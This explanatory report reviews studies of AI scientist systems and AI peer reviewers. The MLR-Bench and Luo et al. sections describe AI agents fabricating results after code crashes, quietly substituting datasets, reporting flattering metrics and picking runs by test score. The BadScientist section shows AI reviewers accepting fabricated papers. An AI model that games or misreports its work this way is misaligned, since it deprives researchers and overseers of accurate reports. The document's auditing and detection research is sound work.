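One of the two unsuccessful papers had more obvious problems. It was about how label noise, meaning wrong answers in training data, affects a model's confidence in its predictions. It reported a calibration error of up to 0.35, but its own figure showed at most about 0.24. It also claimed that a standard correction called temperature scaling had helped only slightly, but the figure it cited contained no temperature-scaling results. Some of its citations appeared as question marks.

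Neither Sakana AI's announcement nor the main text of the *Nature* paper gives an Automated Reviewer score for the successful paper to compare with its human scores. Yamada and colleagues report only that, with recent models, the Automated Reviewer's scores for the system's papers on average approach borderline acceptability for a workshop.

The system has also changed since the workshop. According to the 2025 report, Claude 3.5 Sonnet wrote the code and GPT-4o gave feedback on it. The version described in *Nature* uses newer models for both jobs and might catch more of these errors.

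### Other AI-written papers that people accepted

In May 2025, a company called Intology announced that the main conference of the Association for Computational Linguistics (ACL) had accepted *Tempest*, a paper from its AI scientist system, Zochi. *Tempest* is about getting language models to break their safety rules over the course of a conversation. A main-conference acceptance would be a stronger result than Sakana AI's workshop acceptance, but people did more of the work on *Tempest*.

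It is not entirely clear how much people contributed. In *Can AI agents conduct open-ended AI research?*, Kirgis, Kapoor and colleagues (2026) say in one place that human involvement was limited to preparing the manuscript, and in another that people also took part in the internal review and the rebuttal, the written reply to the reviewers. A good rebuttal can resolve a reviewer's doubts and lead to a higher score, so if people helped write it, the acceptance is partly evidence of their skill at defending the paper.

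Sakana AI mentions another group that submitted partly AI-written papers to ICLR 2025's Tiny Papers track, which has lower requirements than most workshops. People wrote the related-work section, polished the language and corrected the citations. By Sakana AI's account, the reviewers on average recommended rejection, but the track accepted the papers anyway, in line with its aim of being inclusive. Sakana AI had an interest in distinguishing its result from a rival's, but the example shows that acceptance can mean very different things.

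Kirgis and colleagues object more broadly to treating acceptances as evidence. Papers are cheap to generate, so a developer can submit many and announce only the ones that are accepted. Sakana AI largely avoided this problem by disclosing all three submissions and stating that it had submitted to no other venue. However, a workshop reviewer with only a few hours may still not find out whether a result is correct.

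### Two papers graded by experts on the same question

Kirgis and colleagues tried a different test, which they call a shadow evaluation. They gave an AI agent the central research question from a paper that was not yet public, so the agent could not look up the answer. The original authors, who had already spent months on the same question, then graded the agent's paper as if they were reviewing for a top conference.

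They did this with two papers that their authors had submitted to NeurIPS 2026. Each agent ran on Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.8 and had six days and $3,000 for model use, plus computing credits. The agents searched the literature, fixed technical problems on rented machines and ran hundreds of experiments. People fixed a software bug, extended the deadline by a day and requested a more readable draft, but they did none of the research.

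The original authors rejected both papers, giving one 2 out of 6 and the other 1 out of 6.

The first paper was about the personas of language models, meaning their stable patterns of behaviour. The agent investigated whether researchers could measure and control these patterns by changing a model's weights, the numbers it learns during training. It chose five traits, including formality and cheerfulness, and trained models to show each one. It measured success mainly by counting words from a list associated with each trait.

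David Africa, one of the original authors, called this measure weak and potentially circular. A model trained on text full of cheerful words will produce more cheerful words, whether or not the method controls anything deeper. He also objected that the traits looked hand-picked and that the training data was small and poorly justified. Even in the main result, changing the weights worked no better than an existing method when both had the same capacity.

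The second paper was about models that make predictions from tables of data. The agent had to design an alarm that would go off when new data made such a model less accurate, and to explain why its approach relied on something special about these models. It tried a few signals from inside the model, found that none worked, and concluded that no such signal would. Viet Nguyen, an author of the original paper, called this conclusion "a huge leap".

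The agent then recommended a general-purpose alarm that used only the model's predictions. Nguyen found that the alarm largely repeated published methods. Its AUROC, a measure on which 0.5 is chance and 1 is perfect, fell from 0.76 on artificial changes in data to 0.60 on real ones.

Kirgis and colleagues checked the logs and code and found no sign that the agents had hidden or misrepresented experiments in the final papers. Assistant agents had invented or misreported results five times, but the main agent caught this each time. Nguyen praised how honestly the second paper described its limitations. The papers failed because their experiments were weak and didn't fully support their conclusions, and an expert could see both problems by reading them.

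The low scores could partly reflect how the test worked. The reviewers knew that an AI had written the papers, and they had their own preferred answers. Africa remarked that the agent's paper "misses the point of our paper". But his objection to the word-counting measure and Nguyen's objection to generalising from a few failed attempts would apply whatever approach each reviewer preferred.

Two papers are also too few to estimate how often agents would fail. Kirgis and colleagues repeated the second task with OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol and saw similar problems, including underpowered experiments and no novel contribution. They could not test Anthropic's strongest model at the time because the company had limited its abilities in AI research. They also disclose that some of the core team are known for doubting that AI research will soon automate itself, which could have affected how they designed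 the test and interpreted the results.

### The AI reviewers in the same test

Each agent could also send its drafts to AI reviewers. One reviewer was a separate agent that saw only the PDF and the NeurIPS review form. It never recommended acceptance, and its final reviews raised several of the experts' main objections. It questioned the first paper's word lists and pointed out that the second paper's failure with six hand-designed measures did not prove that nothing would work.

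This is some of the better evidence that an AI reviewer can find serious weaknesses when they are visible in the text. But the reviewer mixed them in with many minor complaints, and the agents mostly responded by adding caveats instead of redesigning the experiments. The reviewer was also too lenient by the experts' standards, usually giving a weak reject to papers the experts rejected outright.

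Another tool, the Stanford Agentic Reviewer, recommended accepting early drafts. The experts did not grade those drafts, but they rejected the revised versions, so the tool's recommendations were probably wrong. Both agents gave the favourable reviews too much weight and cited them in their final reports.

The stricter reviewer's record is hard to interpret because both papers deserved rejection. As Kirgis and colleagues acknowledge, the reviewer may have recognised poor research, or it may simply reject everything. Finding out which would require testing it on good papers as well.

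## Flawed experiments that the finished paper does not show

The experts in that test could see what was wrong with both papers by reading them, but some faults leave no trace in the text. In *The More You Automate, the Less You See*, Luo, Kasirzadeh and Shah (2025) tested AI scientist systems for four such faults, then measured how well a language model could detect them with and without access to the research artifacts. The version published under the same title in the *Proceedings of the National Academy of Sciences* (Luo, Kasirzadeh and Shah, 2026) reports the same experiments on the systems and a revised detection test.

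Luo and colleagues ran version 2 of Sakana's AI Scientist, with OpenAI's o3-mini writing the code, and Agent Laboratory, another open-source system that takes a project from literature review to finished report. Both worked on a problem they had invented so that it could not have been in any model's training data. Each item is a row of coloured shapes, and a hidden rule labels the row "accept" or "reject". A rule might accept a row only if it has exactly three triangles and its fourth shape is red. The system has to develop a program that learns the rule from labelled examples. Because the researchers had made the data, they knew how hard each dataset was and how well a legitimate method could do on it.

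### Choosing easy benchmarks

A benchmark is a standard dataset for comparing methods. Someone who tests a method only on easy benchmarks can report high scores without mentioning the harder ones.

Luo and colleagues made 20 benchmarks of increasing difficulty, gave them random five-letter names and shuffled the list for every run. The list showed the best previous score for each benchmark, which was higher for the easier ones. The system had to choose four.

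Agent Laboratory mostly chose benchmarks by their position on the list. It took the first four in 82% of the 945 runs in which it made a choice, and removing the previous scores barely changed this. The AI Scientist was influenced by the scores. When it could see the scores, 47% of its choices came from the easiest of five difficulty levels, compared with 18% when it could not.

The systems had only the benchmarks' names and scores, so they could not have judged which benchmarks were most relevant. They could still have picked benchmarks with a range of scores, as a careful researcher would. In an established field, this is probably the easiest of the four faults to spot from the paper, because an expert may notice that a well-known hard benchmark is missing.

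### Data leakage and substituted data

Data leakage means that information from the test data reaches a model before the test, as when the bird-song program trained on its own test recordings. To detect it, Luo and colleagues mislabeled 20% or 30% of the test examples. A program that had learned the rule perfectly would be marked wrong on every mislabeled example and score 80% or 70%. A score well above that would suggest that the program had seen the test labels. The researchers did not tell the systems about the wrong labels, but gave them 80% or 70% as the best previous result.

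Each system did 20 runs, and Luo and colleagues found no clear case of leakage, but they found that both systems sometimes used different data from what they had received. Agent Laboratory did so twice. It used only part of the dataset in one run, scoring 71% against a ceiling of 70%, and made up its own dataset in the other. The AI Scientist cut down or replaced the data in five runs. Three of these scored 100% and a fourth scored 97% where the ceiling was 70%.

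Neither Agent Laboratory paper disclosed the change, and the AI Scientist's papers sometimes didn't either. According to Undark (2026), the systems seem to have sometimes invented a dataset while stating in the final report that they had used the original.

Luck could explain a score one point above the ceiling on a smaller test set, but not a perfect score when 30% of the labels are wrong. A reader of the paper would not know about the wrong labels, though, and could mistake 100% for a breakthrough. The problem was even harder to detect in the run where Agent Laboratory invented its data, because the score was 66%, well below the ceiling.

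### Choosing a flattering metric

Researchers can often measure success in several ways, and a paper that reports only the most flattering measure misleads its readers. To test for this, Luo and colleagues invented two equally reasonable metrics. The first, shape-weighted accuracy, gives more credit for rows with more kinds of shape:

shape-weighted accuracy = (sum of the number of different shapes in each correctly labelled row) ÷ (the same sum over all rows)

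If a test has one row with four kinds of shape and one row with a single kind, a program that gets only the first row right scores 4/5, or 80%. Colour-weighted accuracy works the same way with colours.

The researchers then made the two metrics diverge. In one condition they flipped the labels of 30% of the test rows that contained all four shapes, which lowered the shape-weighted score more. In the other they did the same with colours. A simple program scored 68.0% by shape and 71.5% by colour in the first condition, and 66.6% and 61.6% in the second. A system that reported only the higher score would be misusing the metrics.

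Which scores Agent Laboratory reported depended mainly on which metric the instructions mentioned first. When they mentioned shape first, it reported only the shape score in all 20 runs, including the ten where that score was the lower one. When they mentioned colour first, it reported both scores in 17 of 20 runs and only the shape score in the other three. Those three were all among the ten runs where the shape score was higher. This fits selective reporting, but a difference of three in ten versus none in ten could easily be chance.

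In 16 of its 40 runs, the AI Scientist reported neither required metric and used others, such as F1 or training loss. Luo and colleagues conclude that the systems followed instructions unreliably and find no clear evidence of deliberate misuse. A reader who had not seen the instructions could not tell that the metric had changed.

### Selecting results after the fact

Machine-learning researchers usually split their data into three parts. They train versions of a model on the first part, use the second (the validation set) to choose a version, and run that version once on the third (the test set). If they choose the version by its test score instead, the score they report is partly due to luck.

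Suppose an AI scientist system writes five versions of a program that identifies bird species from their songs, and each version would be right for 70% of new recordings. The test set has only 200 recordings, so chance moves the scores by a few points. The five versions score 67%, 69.5%, 70%, 71.5% and 74%, and an older method scores 72%. The system keeps the version that scored 74% and reports that it "identified the species in 74% of 200 held-out recordings, compared with 72% for the previous method".

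All of that is true. The model never trained on the test recordings, the code does what the paper describes, and anyone who reruns it will get 74%. The paper reads like an honest report of a single run because the other four scores appear only in the log. But the new program is right only 70% of the time, and if the older method's 72% is accurate, the paper has the comparison backwards. The overestimate also grows with the number of versions tried. If chance affects each version independently, the best of five will score about 74% on average and the best of twenty about 76%.

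To test whether AI scientist systems select results this way, Luo and colleagues took 20 research projects from each system, with five candidate runs in each, and ranked the runs by their training and validation results. They then reversed the test scores, so that the top-ranked run had the worst test score, and changed nothing else. A system that ignored test scores would have chosen the same runs. Each system made 200 choices with the original scores and 200 with the reversed ones.

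| Run the system chose | Agent Laboratory, original scores | Agent Laboratory, reversed scores | AI Scientist, original scores | AI Scientist, reversed scores |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Best on training and validation | 78.5% | 43.5% | 82.0% | 31.5% |
| Worst on training and validation | 1.0% | 10.0% | 0.0% | 49.0% |

The problem arises because, in both systems, the language model that judges the competing runs also receives their test results. Developers could remove most of the problem by withholding the test scores until the system has chosen a run.

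The reversal produced some odd-looking runs, with high validation accuracy and a very low test score. That pattern can be a sign of a bug, so a judge might have some reason to avoid those runs. The experiment shows that test scores sway the choice, but it does not measure how much ordinary papers from these systems overstate their results.

### Detection with and without the artifacts

Luo and colleagues then tested whether a language model could detect these faults. They gave the model one project at a time, told it which fault to look for, and supplied rules for recognising it. The model had only the paper in one condition, and the paper, code and logs in the other.

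In the 2026 test, the model was right 53.7% of the time when given only the paper and 81.5% when also given the artifacts. Half of the 200 projects were flawed, so guessing would have scored 50%. This test also covered a fifth fault, the undisclosed replacement of a dataset.

The 2025 test used Google's Gemini 2.5 Flash and 200 projects for each fault. Its results were lower overall, but they show how the benefit varies.

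| Fault | Accuracy with paper only | Accuracy with paper, logs and code | Source of the flawed examples |
|---|---|---|---|
| Benchmark choice | 57.5% | 72.5% | The systems' own runs |
| Data leakage | 45.5% | 80.0% | Inserted by the researchers |
| Metric misuse | 49.0% | 73.5% | Inserted by the researchers |
| Selection after the fact | 53.5% | 70.0% | The systems' own runs |
| All four | 51.4% | 74.0% | Both |

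The researchers inserted data leakage by editing a project's code and changing its logs to match. A model that read only the paper therefore had little or nothing to find, and part of the gap between the two conditions comes from the test's design. For the two faults that the systems produced themselves, the artifacts improved accuracy by about 16 points, roughly half the improvement for the inserted faults. The smaller figure is probably a better guide to real papers.

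In another respect the test was easier than real reviewing, because the model was told which fault to look for. An AI reviewer using an ordinary conference form is not. Luo and colleagues describe their tool as a set of guided prompts for particular faults and warn that it may miss others.

False alarms are also a problem. With the artifacts, the 2025 model wrongly flagged 30% of the clean projects. The accuracy and F1 score from 2026 imply that about 16% of clean projects were wrongly flagged and about 79% of flawed ones were detected. If 10 of 100 projects had a given fault, a model with the 2026 rates would flag about 8 of them and about 14 clean ones, and someone would still have to check each flag.

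### Results invented after a crash

In *MLR-Bench*, Chen, Xiong and colleagues (2025) found a cruder fault: results that did not come from real experiments. They collected 201 research topics from machine-learning workshops and built a simple AI scientist system called MLR-Agent. For ten of the topics, Claude Code, Anthropic's coding agent, ran the experiments using Claude 3.7 Sonnet. In eight of the ten, the reported results came from synthetic or placeholder data.

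The logs show that when the code failed because of a runtime error or a missing software package, the agent generated plausible results and carried on without reporting the failure. It did this even when instructed not to fabricate results. Lu and colleagues gave the first AI Scientist a similar instruction for the writing stage, where it can't help if the numbers are already false.

Chen and colleagues suspect that the agent has learned to favour output that looks complete. It can therefore fabricate data without intending to deceive. For example, if the bird-song recordings fail to download, the agent might write a few lines of code that generate random accuracies around 90% for the plotting program, with a comment calling them "simulated". The plot looks normal, and the model that writes the paper describes the numbers as measurements. Someone who reads only the PDF never sees the comment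 and cannot distinguish the paper from one whose data were fabricated on purpose.

Chen and colleagues also compared MLR-Agent with version 2 of the AI Scientist on the ten topics. Two AI judges looked for faked results, methods described in the paper but not implemented in the code, false citations and mathematical errors, and people then checked the evidence. Faked results and unimplemented methods each appeared in more than half of MLR-Agent's papers and almost all of the AI Scientist's. These counts may be too low, because people checked what the judges had flagged rather than auditing every paper from scratch.

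*Why LLMs Aren't Scientists Yet* describes similar behaviour in another AI scientist system. Three of its developers' research ideas failed and one led to a published paper. The recurring problems the developers list include code that drifts from the planned method and a tendency to declare success despite obvious failure.

### How the AI judge compared with experts

MLR-Bench's AI reviewer, MLR-Judge, averages the scores of Gemini 2.5 Pro and Claude 3.7 Sonnet. Chen and colleagues compared it with ten experienced conference reviewers, two of whom scored each paper. On all five criteria, the judge's scores differed from a human's by about as much as two humans' scores differed from each other, and no difference was statistically significant. The researchers take this as evidence that the judge can stand in for human reviewers.

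The average hides a large disagreement between the two models, however. These are their overall scores out of 10 for the papers in the comparison with the AI Scientist:

| System that wrote the papers | Gemini's score | Claude's score | Average |
|---|---|---|---|
| AI Scientist, version 2 | 5.0 | 3.5 | 4.25 |
| MLR-Agent | 2.2 | 5.7 | 3.95 |

Gemini rated the AI Scientist well above MLR-Agent and Claude did the reverse, so the ranking depends on which judge a developer uses. For soundness, the score that fabricated results should lower most, Gemini gave MLR-Agent's papers 2.0 and Claude gave them 5.6. Claude's overall scores for these papers averaged 5.7, so at least some of them would have reached MLR-Bench's acceptance threshold of 6 if Claude had been the only judge.

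Both judges had the experiment code. Chen and colleagues say access to the code helped MLR-Judge find more fabrications than the human reviewers, who mainly read the papers. But Claude's scores show that a reviewer can have the evidence and still give it little weight.

The human reviewers caught some fabrications from the text alone. One noticed that random sampling had a reported score of 0.65 when it should have scored about 0.5. In another case, a reviewer doubted an implausibly high R², while MLR-Judge found the simulated data in the code. On average, the human reviewers gave the papers 4.42 out of 10 for soundness, and MLR-Judge gave them 3.73.

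### Evidence from 2026

The models in both studies date from 2025 or earlier. Research from 2026 has found related faults in other systems, but it used different tasks and definitions, so its percentages can't be compared directly with MLR-Bench's eight out of ten.

- *Beyond Execution* (2026) had AI agents reproduce published research in 30 tasks. Its own system ran successfully 93% of the time. The most common hidden failures were incomplete experiments (53.3%) and unannounced weakening of the planned procedure (20.0%), and a check that the program had finished without an error would have missed both.
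- Wang, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Making AI Scientists Auditable from Evidence to Claim*, checked claims against the sources, code or experiments that were supposed to support them. In their own system, which they had designed to keep the two connected, between 3.6% and 16.7% of claims did not match, depending on the task and the type of evidence. Three other systems did worse in every comparison.
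- Liu, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Winning Reviews, Losing Discovery?*, cite a benchmark called SciIntegrity-Bench, in which 34.2% of 231 runs failed or produced flawed output. Its designers had deliberately created situations that tempt a system to cut corners, so the figure does not estimate how often this happens in ordinary use.

In the shadow evaluation by Kirgis and colleagues, the main agent caught every result that its assistants had invented or misreported, which gives some reason for optimism. But the evaluation covered only two projects, so it can't show how reliably newer systems catch such results.

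### Why a better reader does not solve the problem

Two projects can produce identical papers even if one team ran a single experiment and the other ran five and reported only the best. A reviewer that sees only the paper will flag both projects with the same probability *p*. It therefore catches the flawed project with probability *p* and clears the honest one with probability 1 − *p*. Its average accuracy across the two is 50% whatever *p* is, which is no better than guessing. A more capable model can't improve on this, because the paper doesn't contain the information that separates the two projects.

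Real papers are rarely identical, and a flawed experiment often leaves some clue. *TAB-AUDIT* (2026) presents a tool that looks for AI-fabricated tables by comparing how predictable a table's wording is with how predictable its numbers are. It identifies many of them from the paper alone, with few false alarms, but is less reliable on tables from models outside its original dataset. Such a tool may help with invented numbers, but it has much less evidence to use when the numbers are real and come from code that runs successfully but implements the wrong algorithm, a problem that *AI for Auto-Research* (2026) describes.

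### Requiring logs and code

Luo and colleagues want journals and conferences to require complete logs and code for any paper that an AI scientist system produced. These should include the system's decisions and intermediate results, so that an auditor can see the experiments the paper leaves out. They also ask developers to keep such records and test their systems for these faults, and they suggest that people check the records before submitting AI-generated papers.

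Luo and colleagues acknowledge the objection that logs take up storage, and answer that AI tools can read even very long ones. Someone still has to check the tools' findings. *What Moves the Ceiling on Automated Audit* (2026) followed up 20 cases in which an AI auditor had flagged code that was supposed to be correct. On the inputs that the auditor's findings pointed to, the code behaved differently from the reference solution in two cases and the same in nine. The other nine findings gave no valid input to test, so this method could not confirm or refute them.

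A venue could save money by auditing papers at random. Liu and colleagues analyse this with a mathematical model in which authors choose between exploratory research and work aimed mainly at getting accepted. Suppose that acceptance-oriented work leaves an author better off by an amount *G* when all reviewing is superficial, and worse off by *L* when all of it is careful. Careful audits then make exploratory research the better choice, however superficial the remaining reviews are, once the audited share of papers exceeds

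*G* ÷ (*G* + *L*)

The venue has to audit just over a quarter of the papers if *L* is three times *G*, and more than three quarters if *G* is three times *L*. Nobody has measured *L* or *G* at a real conference. An auditor that misses many faults would reduce *L*, so the venue would have to audit a larger share of the papers.

Confidentiality is a harder problem because logs can reveal a company's prompts, methods and private data. Some AI scientist systems are not open source, including Zochi, whose paper the ACL conference accepted. Luo and colleagues say that any requirement should take proprietary systems into account, but they do not say how. A venue could let an auditor inspect the records privately, although readers would then have to trust the auditor.

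Logs can also be incomplete or false. Luo and colleagues altered logs to create some of their test cases, and a dishonest author could do the same to hide a fault. Even accurate logs may cover too little. An author could run a system twenty times on the same question and submit only the most impressive paper, with a complete and accurate log of that run. The venue would also need the logs of the other nineteen runs to detect this.

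## Fabricated papers before a panel of AI reviewers

The AI scientist systems in those tests did attempt the research. In *BadScientist*, Jiang, Feng and colleagues (2025) instead had OpenAI's GPT-5 write papers reporting experiments that nobody had run, then submitted them to a panel of three AI reviewers. The reviewers often accepted these papers, sometimes after writing that the results looked suspicious.

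### The panel and its two thresholds

The reviewers were OpenAI's o3, o4-mini and GPT-4.1. (Sakana's current Automated Reviewer also uses o4-mini.) Each model read a paper once and returned comments and scores. None could run code, and they did not discuss the paper with each other. Jiang and colleagues averaged the three overall scores, each out of 10, and counted a paper as accepted if the average reached a threshold.

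A model's 7 does not necessarily mean what a human reviewer's 7 means, so the researchers calibrated the panel on real papers. They took 200 submissions to ICLR 2025, chosen to have the same mix of human scores and outcomes as the whole conference, and had the panel review them. This gave two thresholds:

- A threshold of 7 comes closest to accepting the same share of papers as ICLR did, 31.73%.
- A threshold of 6.667 is the lowest at which papers with that score or higher had at least an even chance of acceptance at ICLR.

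The two thresholds are only one point apart. Each of the three reviewers gives a whole-number score, so the average moves in steps of a third. A paper needs 21 points in total to pass the stricter threshold and 20 to pass the looser one.

As with Sakana's reviewer, choosing a threshold does not make the panel better at telling good papers from bad. The sample is also fairly small. Jiang and colleagues calculate that an acceptance rate estimated from 200 papers could be off by about 11 percentage points.

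### How many fabricated papers the panel accepted

GPT-5 wrote six sets of about 100 papers each on 25 machine-learning topics. The panel accepted between 32% and 67% of the papers in a set at the stricter threshold, and between 49% and 82% at the looser one.

The panel accepted fabricated papers about as often as real ICLR submissions in the set that did worst, and about twice as often in the set that did best. A panel that could recognise fabricated research would have accepted almost none of these papers at either threshold.

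Other researchers usually quote the 82% figure, but the 67% is easier to interpret. Both come from the same set of papers, and the looser threshold behind the 82% also accepts more real papers. The jump from 67% to 82% means that about 15% of the papers in the set scored exactly 20 points, so a single point from one reviewer determined whether they were accepted. Liu and colleagues add that the 82% is the result of an AI review, not any conference's acceptance rate for such papers.

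The abstract that the ACL lists for the conference version, *BadScientist* (Jiang, Feng and colleagues, 2026), gives the highest acceptance rate as 18%, but the *BadScientist* project page and the 2025 paper's results both give 82%. The 18% is probably a mistake, since it is lower than the rate for any of the six sets at either threshold. It is also the share of papers that the panel rejected in the set with 82% acceptance.

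It's less clear why the papers did so well. They were compared with real conference submissions, not with papers in which GPT-5 honestly reported real experiments. The false results may have misled the reviewers, or the reviewers may have favored GPT-5's writing style.

*How Far Are We From True Auto-Research?* (2026) covers AI-written papers that nobody had set out to fabricate. Its AI reviewer, SAR, recommended accepting 76 of 100 papers that ICLR 2025 had accepted and 52 of 100 that ICLR had rejected. For papers by four AI systems, the rate ranged from 5% to 41%. SAR was harder on AI-written papers than on papers the conference had rejected, which counts against the idea that AI reviewers favour any fluent AI-written text. The reviewer and acceptance rule differed from those used for the fabricated papers, so the percentages aren't exactly comparable. A likely reason for the contrast is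 that an honest system has to report its experiments' results, which are often disappointing, while a fabricating system can make up better ones.

### Concerns in the comments, acceptance in the scores

Jiang and colleagues also had GPT-5 read the reviews and mark each one that raised an integrity concern. In the set with the highest acceptance rate, 39.5% of the papers had at least one review marked this way. The highest share in any set was 51.7%, and in several others it was about a third.

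In most sets, most of the fabricated papers therefore drew no concern from any of the three models. In the set with 67% acceptance, the panel accepted many more papers than it questioned, so more than a quarter of the papers in that set must have been accepted without any reviewer raising a concern.

More surprisingly, reviewers often raised an integrity concern about a paper and then gave it an accepting score. Jiang and colleagues call this a "concern-acceptance conflict" and report it as a percentage for each model and each set. Some percentages are very high, such as 100% for o4-mini in three of the six sets, but they are based on very few papers. The table gives approximate counts calculated from the published percentages.

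| Reviewer | Papers it questioned, per set | Questioned papers with an accepting score, all sets |
|---|---|---|
| o3 | 22 to 44 | 61 of 179 (34%) |
| o4-mini | 2 to 7 | 22 of 27 (81%) |
| GPT-4.1 | 1 to 7 | 11 of 22 (50%) |

Only o3 questioned enough papers for its percentage to be meaningful. It gave accepting scores to about a third of the papers it doubted. That is still a serious failure, since all of these papers were fabricated, but it is far below 100%. The figures for the other two models show that the conflict occurs but give little indication of how often.

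Jiang and colleagues also do not report how often o3 gave accepting scores to papers that drew no concern. If the rate was, say, 60%, then a concern went with a large drop in acceptance, and the comments and scores were connected, just not strongly enough. If it was also about a third, the concerns had no relation to the scores.

The strength of a concern matters too. A reviewer of the bird-song paper might ask the authors to release their recordings so that others can confirm the result, or might say that the accuracies look invented. A reader could count both as integrity concerns, but only the second is hard to reconcile with a recommendation to accept. GPT-5 made a yes-or-no judgement about each review, and the researchers deliberately left people out of the process.

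A reviewer's overall score can conflict with its comments partly because review forms don't require the score to follow from them. Human reviewers can also contradict themselves this way, but Jiang and colleagues' panel had no area chair to notice the contradiction.

*Intelligence Is Not the Bottleneck* (2026) describes an AI reviewer that sometimes made the opposite mistake and let its concerns lower its scores too much. It gave low scores to papers that ICLR had accepted for oral presentation, citing real weaknesses such as a theory whose assumptions did not match practice. Human reviewers had often noticed the same weaknesses but judged that the contribution outweighed them. A valuable contribution can outweigh a flaw in a theory but not an invented experiment, so a reviewer needs to treat the two kinds of concern differently, and a single overall score doesn't encourage that.

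### Asking the reviewers to check for fabrication

Jiang and colleagues tried the obvious remedy of telling the reviewers to look for fabrication. They used 100 papers, half of them fabricated and half real ICLR 2025 submissions. In one version, each model wrote its usual review and also labeled the paper as fabricated or not, quoting lines as evidence. In the other, it only gave the label.

With the added check, the share of papers that drew an integrity concern from at least one reviewer rose from 57% to 86%. But the acceptance rate also rose, from 28% to 44% at the stricter threshold and from 37% to 58% at the looser one.

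Jiang and colleagues take this as a sign that the reviewers' suspicions have little influence on their scores. They may be right, but the published acceptance rates don't separate the 50 real papers from the 50 fabricated ones. The 16 additional acceptances could all be real papers, in which case the check made the panel more generous to honest authors without making it easier to fool, or they could all be fabricated, in which case the check made it much easier to fool.

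The rise in concerns is also not much use to an editor, because the panel questioned most of the real papers too. Only 50 of the papers were fabricated, so if the panel questioned 86, those included at least 36 of the 50 real papers, or 72%.

The exact starting figure is 57.3%, which is not a possible share of 100 papers. It fits 51 out of 89, and 89 is also the only total up to 100 that fits the three individual reviewers' rates before the change. *TAB-AUDIT* notes that forensic researchers use the same kind of arithmetic, known as a GRIM test, to check reported averages. There may be an innocent explanation, such as missing or unusable reviews, but the rates before and after the change may not cover exactly the same papers.

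The labels are easier to judge, because Jiang and colleagues separate the fabricated papers from the real ones.

| Reviewer and task | Fabricated papers labelled fabricated | Real papers labelled fabricated | Accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| o3, review and label | 81.6% | 44.9% | 67% |
| o3, label only | 98.0% | 84.0% | 57% |
| o4-mini, review and label | 0.0% | 8.0% | 46% |
| o4-mini, label only | 64.0% | 74.0% | 45% |
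| GPT-4.1, review and label | 0.0% | 0.0% | 50% |
| GPT-4.1, label only | 24.0% | 12.0% | 56% |

Guessing would be right about half the time, and on 100 papers it could easily score anywhere from 40% to 60%. Only o3's result with the full review is clearly better than that. When o3 gave only a label, it detected 98% of the fabricated papers but also called 84% of the real ones fabricated. o4-mini, also giving only a label, flagged real papers slightly more often than fabricated ones.

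The o3 model did better when it also had to write a review, perhaps because working through the paper gave it more specific grounds for its label. The other two models did worse or no better, so this is at most weak evidence that writing a review helps.

The instruction was ambiguous because it was to detect AI-generated content, but the label was about fabrication. An honest author may have run every experiment and then used a language model to polish the text. If a reviewer correctly detected the AI-written prose and labelled the paper fabricated, the result would still count as a false alarm. Prompting the models to judge only whether the reported experiments had taken place might have produced different results.

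### Requiring a person to approve questioned papers

Jiang and colleagues propose a rule that would connect the comments to the decision. If a reviewer raised an integrity concern, the paper could not be accepted unless a senior human reviewer overrode it. They also want venues to record what each AI reviewer received and wrote. They think a concern should only trigger further checks, and that the author should be presumed innocent and able to appeal.

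The rule would have caught the fabricated papers that a reviewer questioned and accepted anyway, but it would not help when no reviewer questions a fabricated paper. Its downside depends on how many honest papers the reviewers question and how common fabrication is.

*When Reviews Gate Access* (2026), a simulation of peer review at AI conferences, sets the share of fabricated submissions at 3.3%, in line with survey estimates. Suppose a conference receives 1,000 papers, 33 of them fabricated, and uses o3 with the full review and label. At the rates in the table, o3 would question about 27 of the fabricated papers and 434 of the other 967. Only about 6% of the questioned papers would be fabricated.

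The rule matters only for papers that would otherwise be accepted, so senior reviewers would not have to look at all 461. If the panel accepts about a third of honest papers whether or not o3 has questioned them, roughly 140 honest papers would need a human decision, along with between 9 and 18 fabricated ones, based on the range of acceptance rates at the stricter threshold. That is a lot of work, but possible for a conference of that size. Telling the fabricated papers from the honest ones would be harder, since a senior reviewer with only the PDF may do no better than o3 did.

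o3 could be quite helpful to a developer filtering the output of an AI scientist system, even though it could be nearly useless as a warning system at a conference. If 80 of 100 papers were fabricated, the same share as in the MLR-Bench runs, and o3's error rates stayed the same, it would question about 65 of the fabricated papers and 9 of the honest ones, so nearly nine in ten of its warnings would be right. The error rates might well change, because results that an agent invents after a crash may look different from those in papers fabricated from the start.

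### What averaging can and cannot fix

Jiang and colleagues also prove a result about panels. A model may give the same paper a 6 on one run and an 8 on the next, and averaging several reviewers makes the outcome steadier. Their bound puts a limit on how often this random variation flips a decision:

chance of a flipped decision ≤ exp(−*M*γ² ÷ (2σ² + ⅔(*b* − *a*)γ))

Here *M* is the number of reviewers, σ is the typical random variation in one reviewer's score, and *a* and *b* are the lowest and highest possible scores. The margin γ is the distance between the threshold and the paper's expected score, the average it would get if the panel reviewed it many times. Because *M* is in the exponent, the limit shrinks quickly as the panel grows.

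The guarantee is weak for a panel of three. With scores from 1 to 10, random variation of 1 point and a margin of 1 point, the upper limit on the chance of error is exp(−3/8), or 69%. The actual chance is much lower, about 4% if the variation follows a normal distribution.

A bigger limitation is that the bound treats the decision implied by the panel's own expected score as correct, whether or not the paper is sound. If the three models would reliably give an invented experiment an 8, the bound guarantees that the panel will reliably accept it.

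Suppose each reviewer's score is made up of three parts:

score = what the paper deserves + shared bias + the reviewer's own random error

The reviewers' random errors are independent and typically 1 point in size. Averaging three scores cancels some of this error, reducing the typical error to 1 ÷ √3, or about 0.58 points. If all three reviewers also score the paper 1 point too high because they favor confident writing, averaging leaves that bias at 1 point.

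Adding reviewers can then make the panel worse. Take a paper that deserves a 6 when the threshold is 6.5. Treating scores as continuous and the errors as normally distributed gives these chances of acceptance:

| Number of reviewers | No shared bias | Shared bias of 1 point |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 31% | 69% |
| 3 | 19% | 81% |
| 10 | 6% | 94% |

Without the bias, a larger panel is more likely to reject the paper, as it should, but the bias reverses this effect and makes a larger panel more likely to accept it.

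Calibration can remove a bias the reviewers share if it affects all papers equally. If the reviewers scored every paper, real or fabricated, a point too high, the researchers would have found this on the ICLR submissions and set the threshold a point higher. Calibration can't remove a bias that applies mainly to fabricated papers, because the calibration set supposedly contained none.

Jiang and colleagues checked their bound on 5,000 simulated papers, and it held. But they gave the simulated reviewers independent random errors, so the check could not show what happens when reviewers make the same mistake. The models on their real panel all came from one company, which also made the model that wrote the papers. Shared preferences are therefore plausible, though the experiment did not measure them. Using reviewers from different companies might reduce the problem, as might pooling the different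 faults they find instead of averaging their scores.

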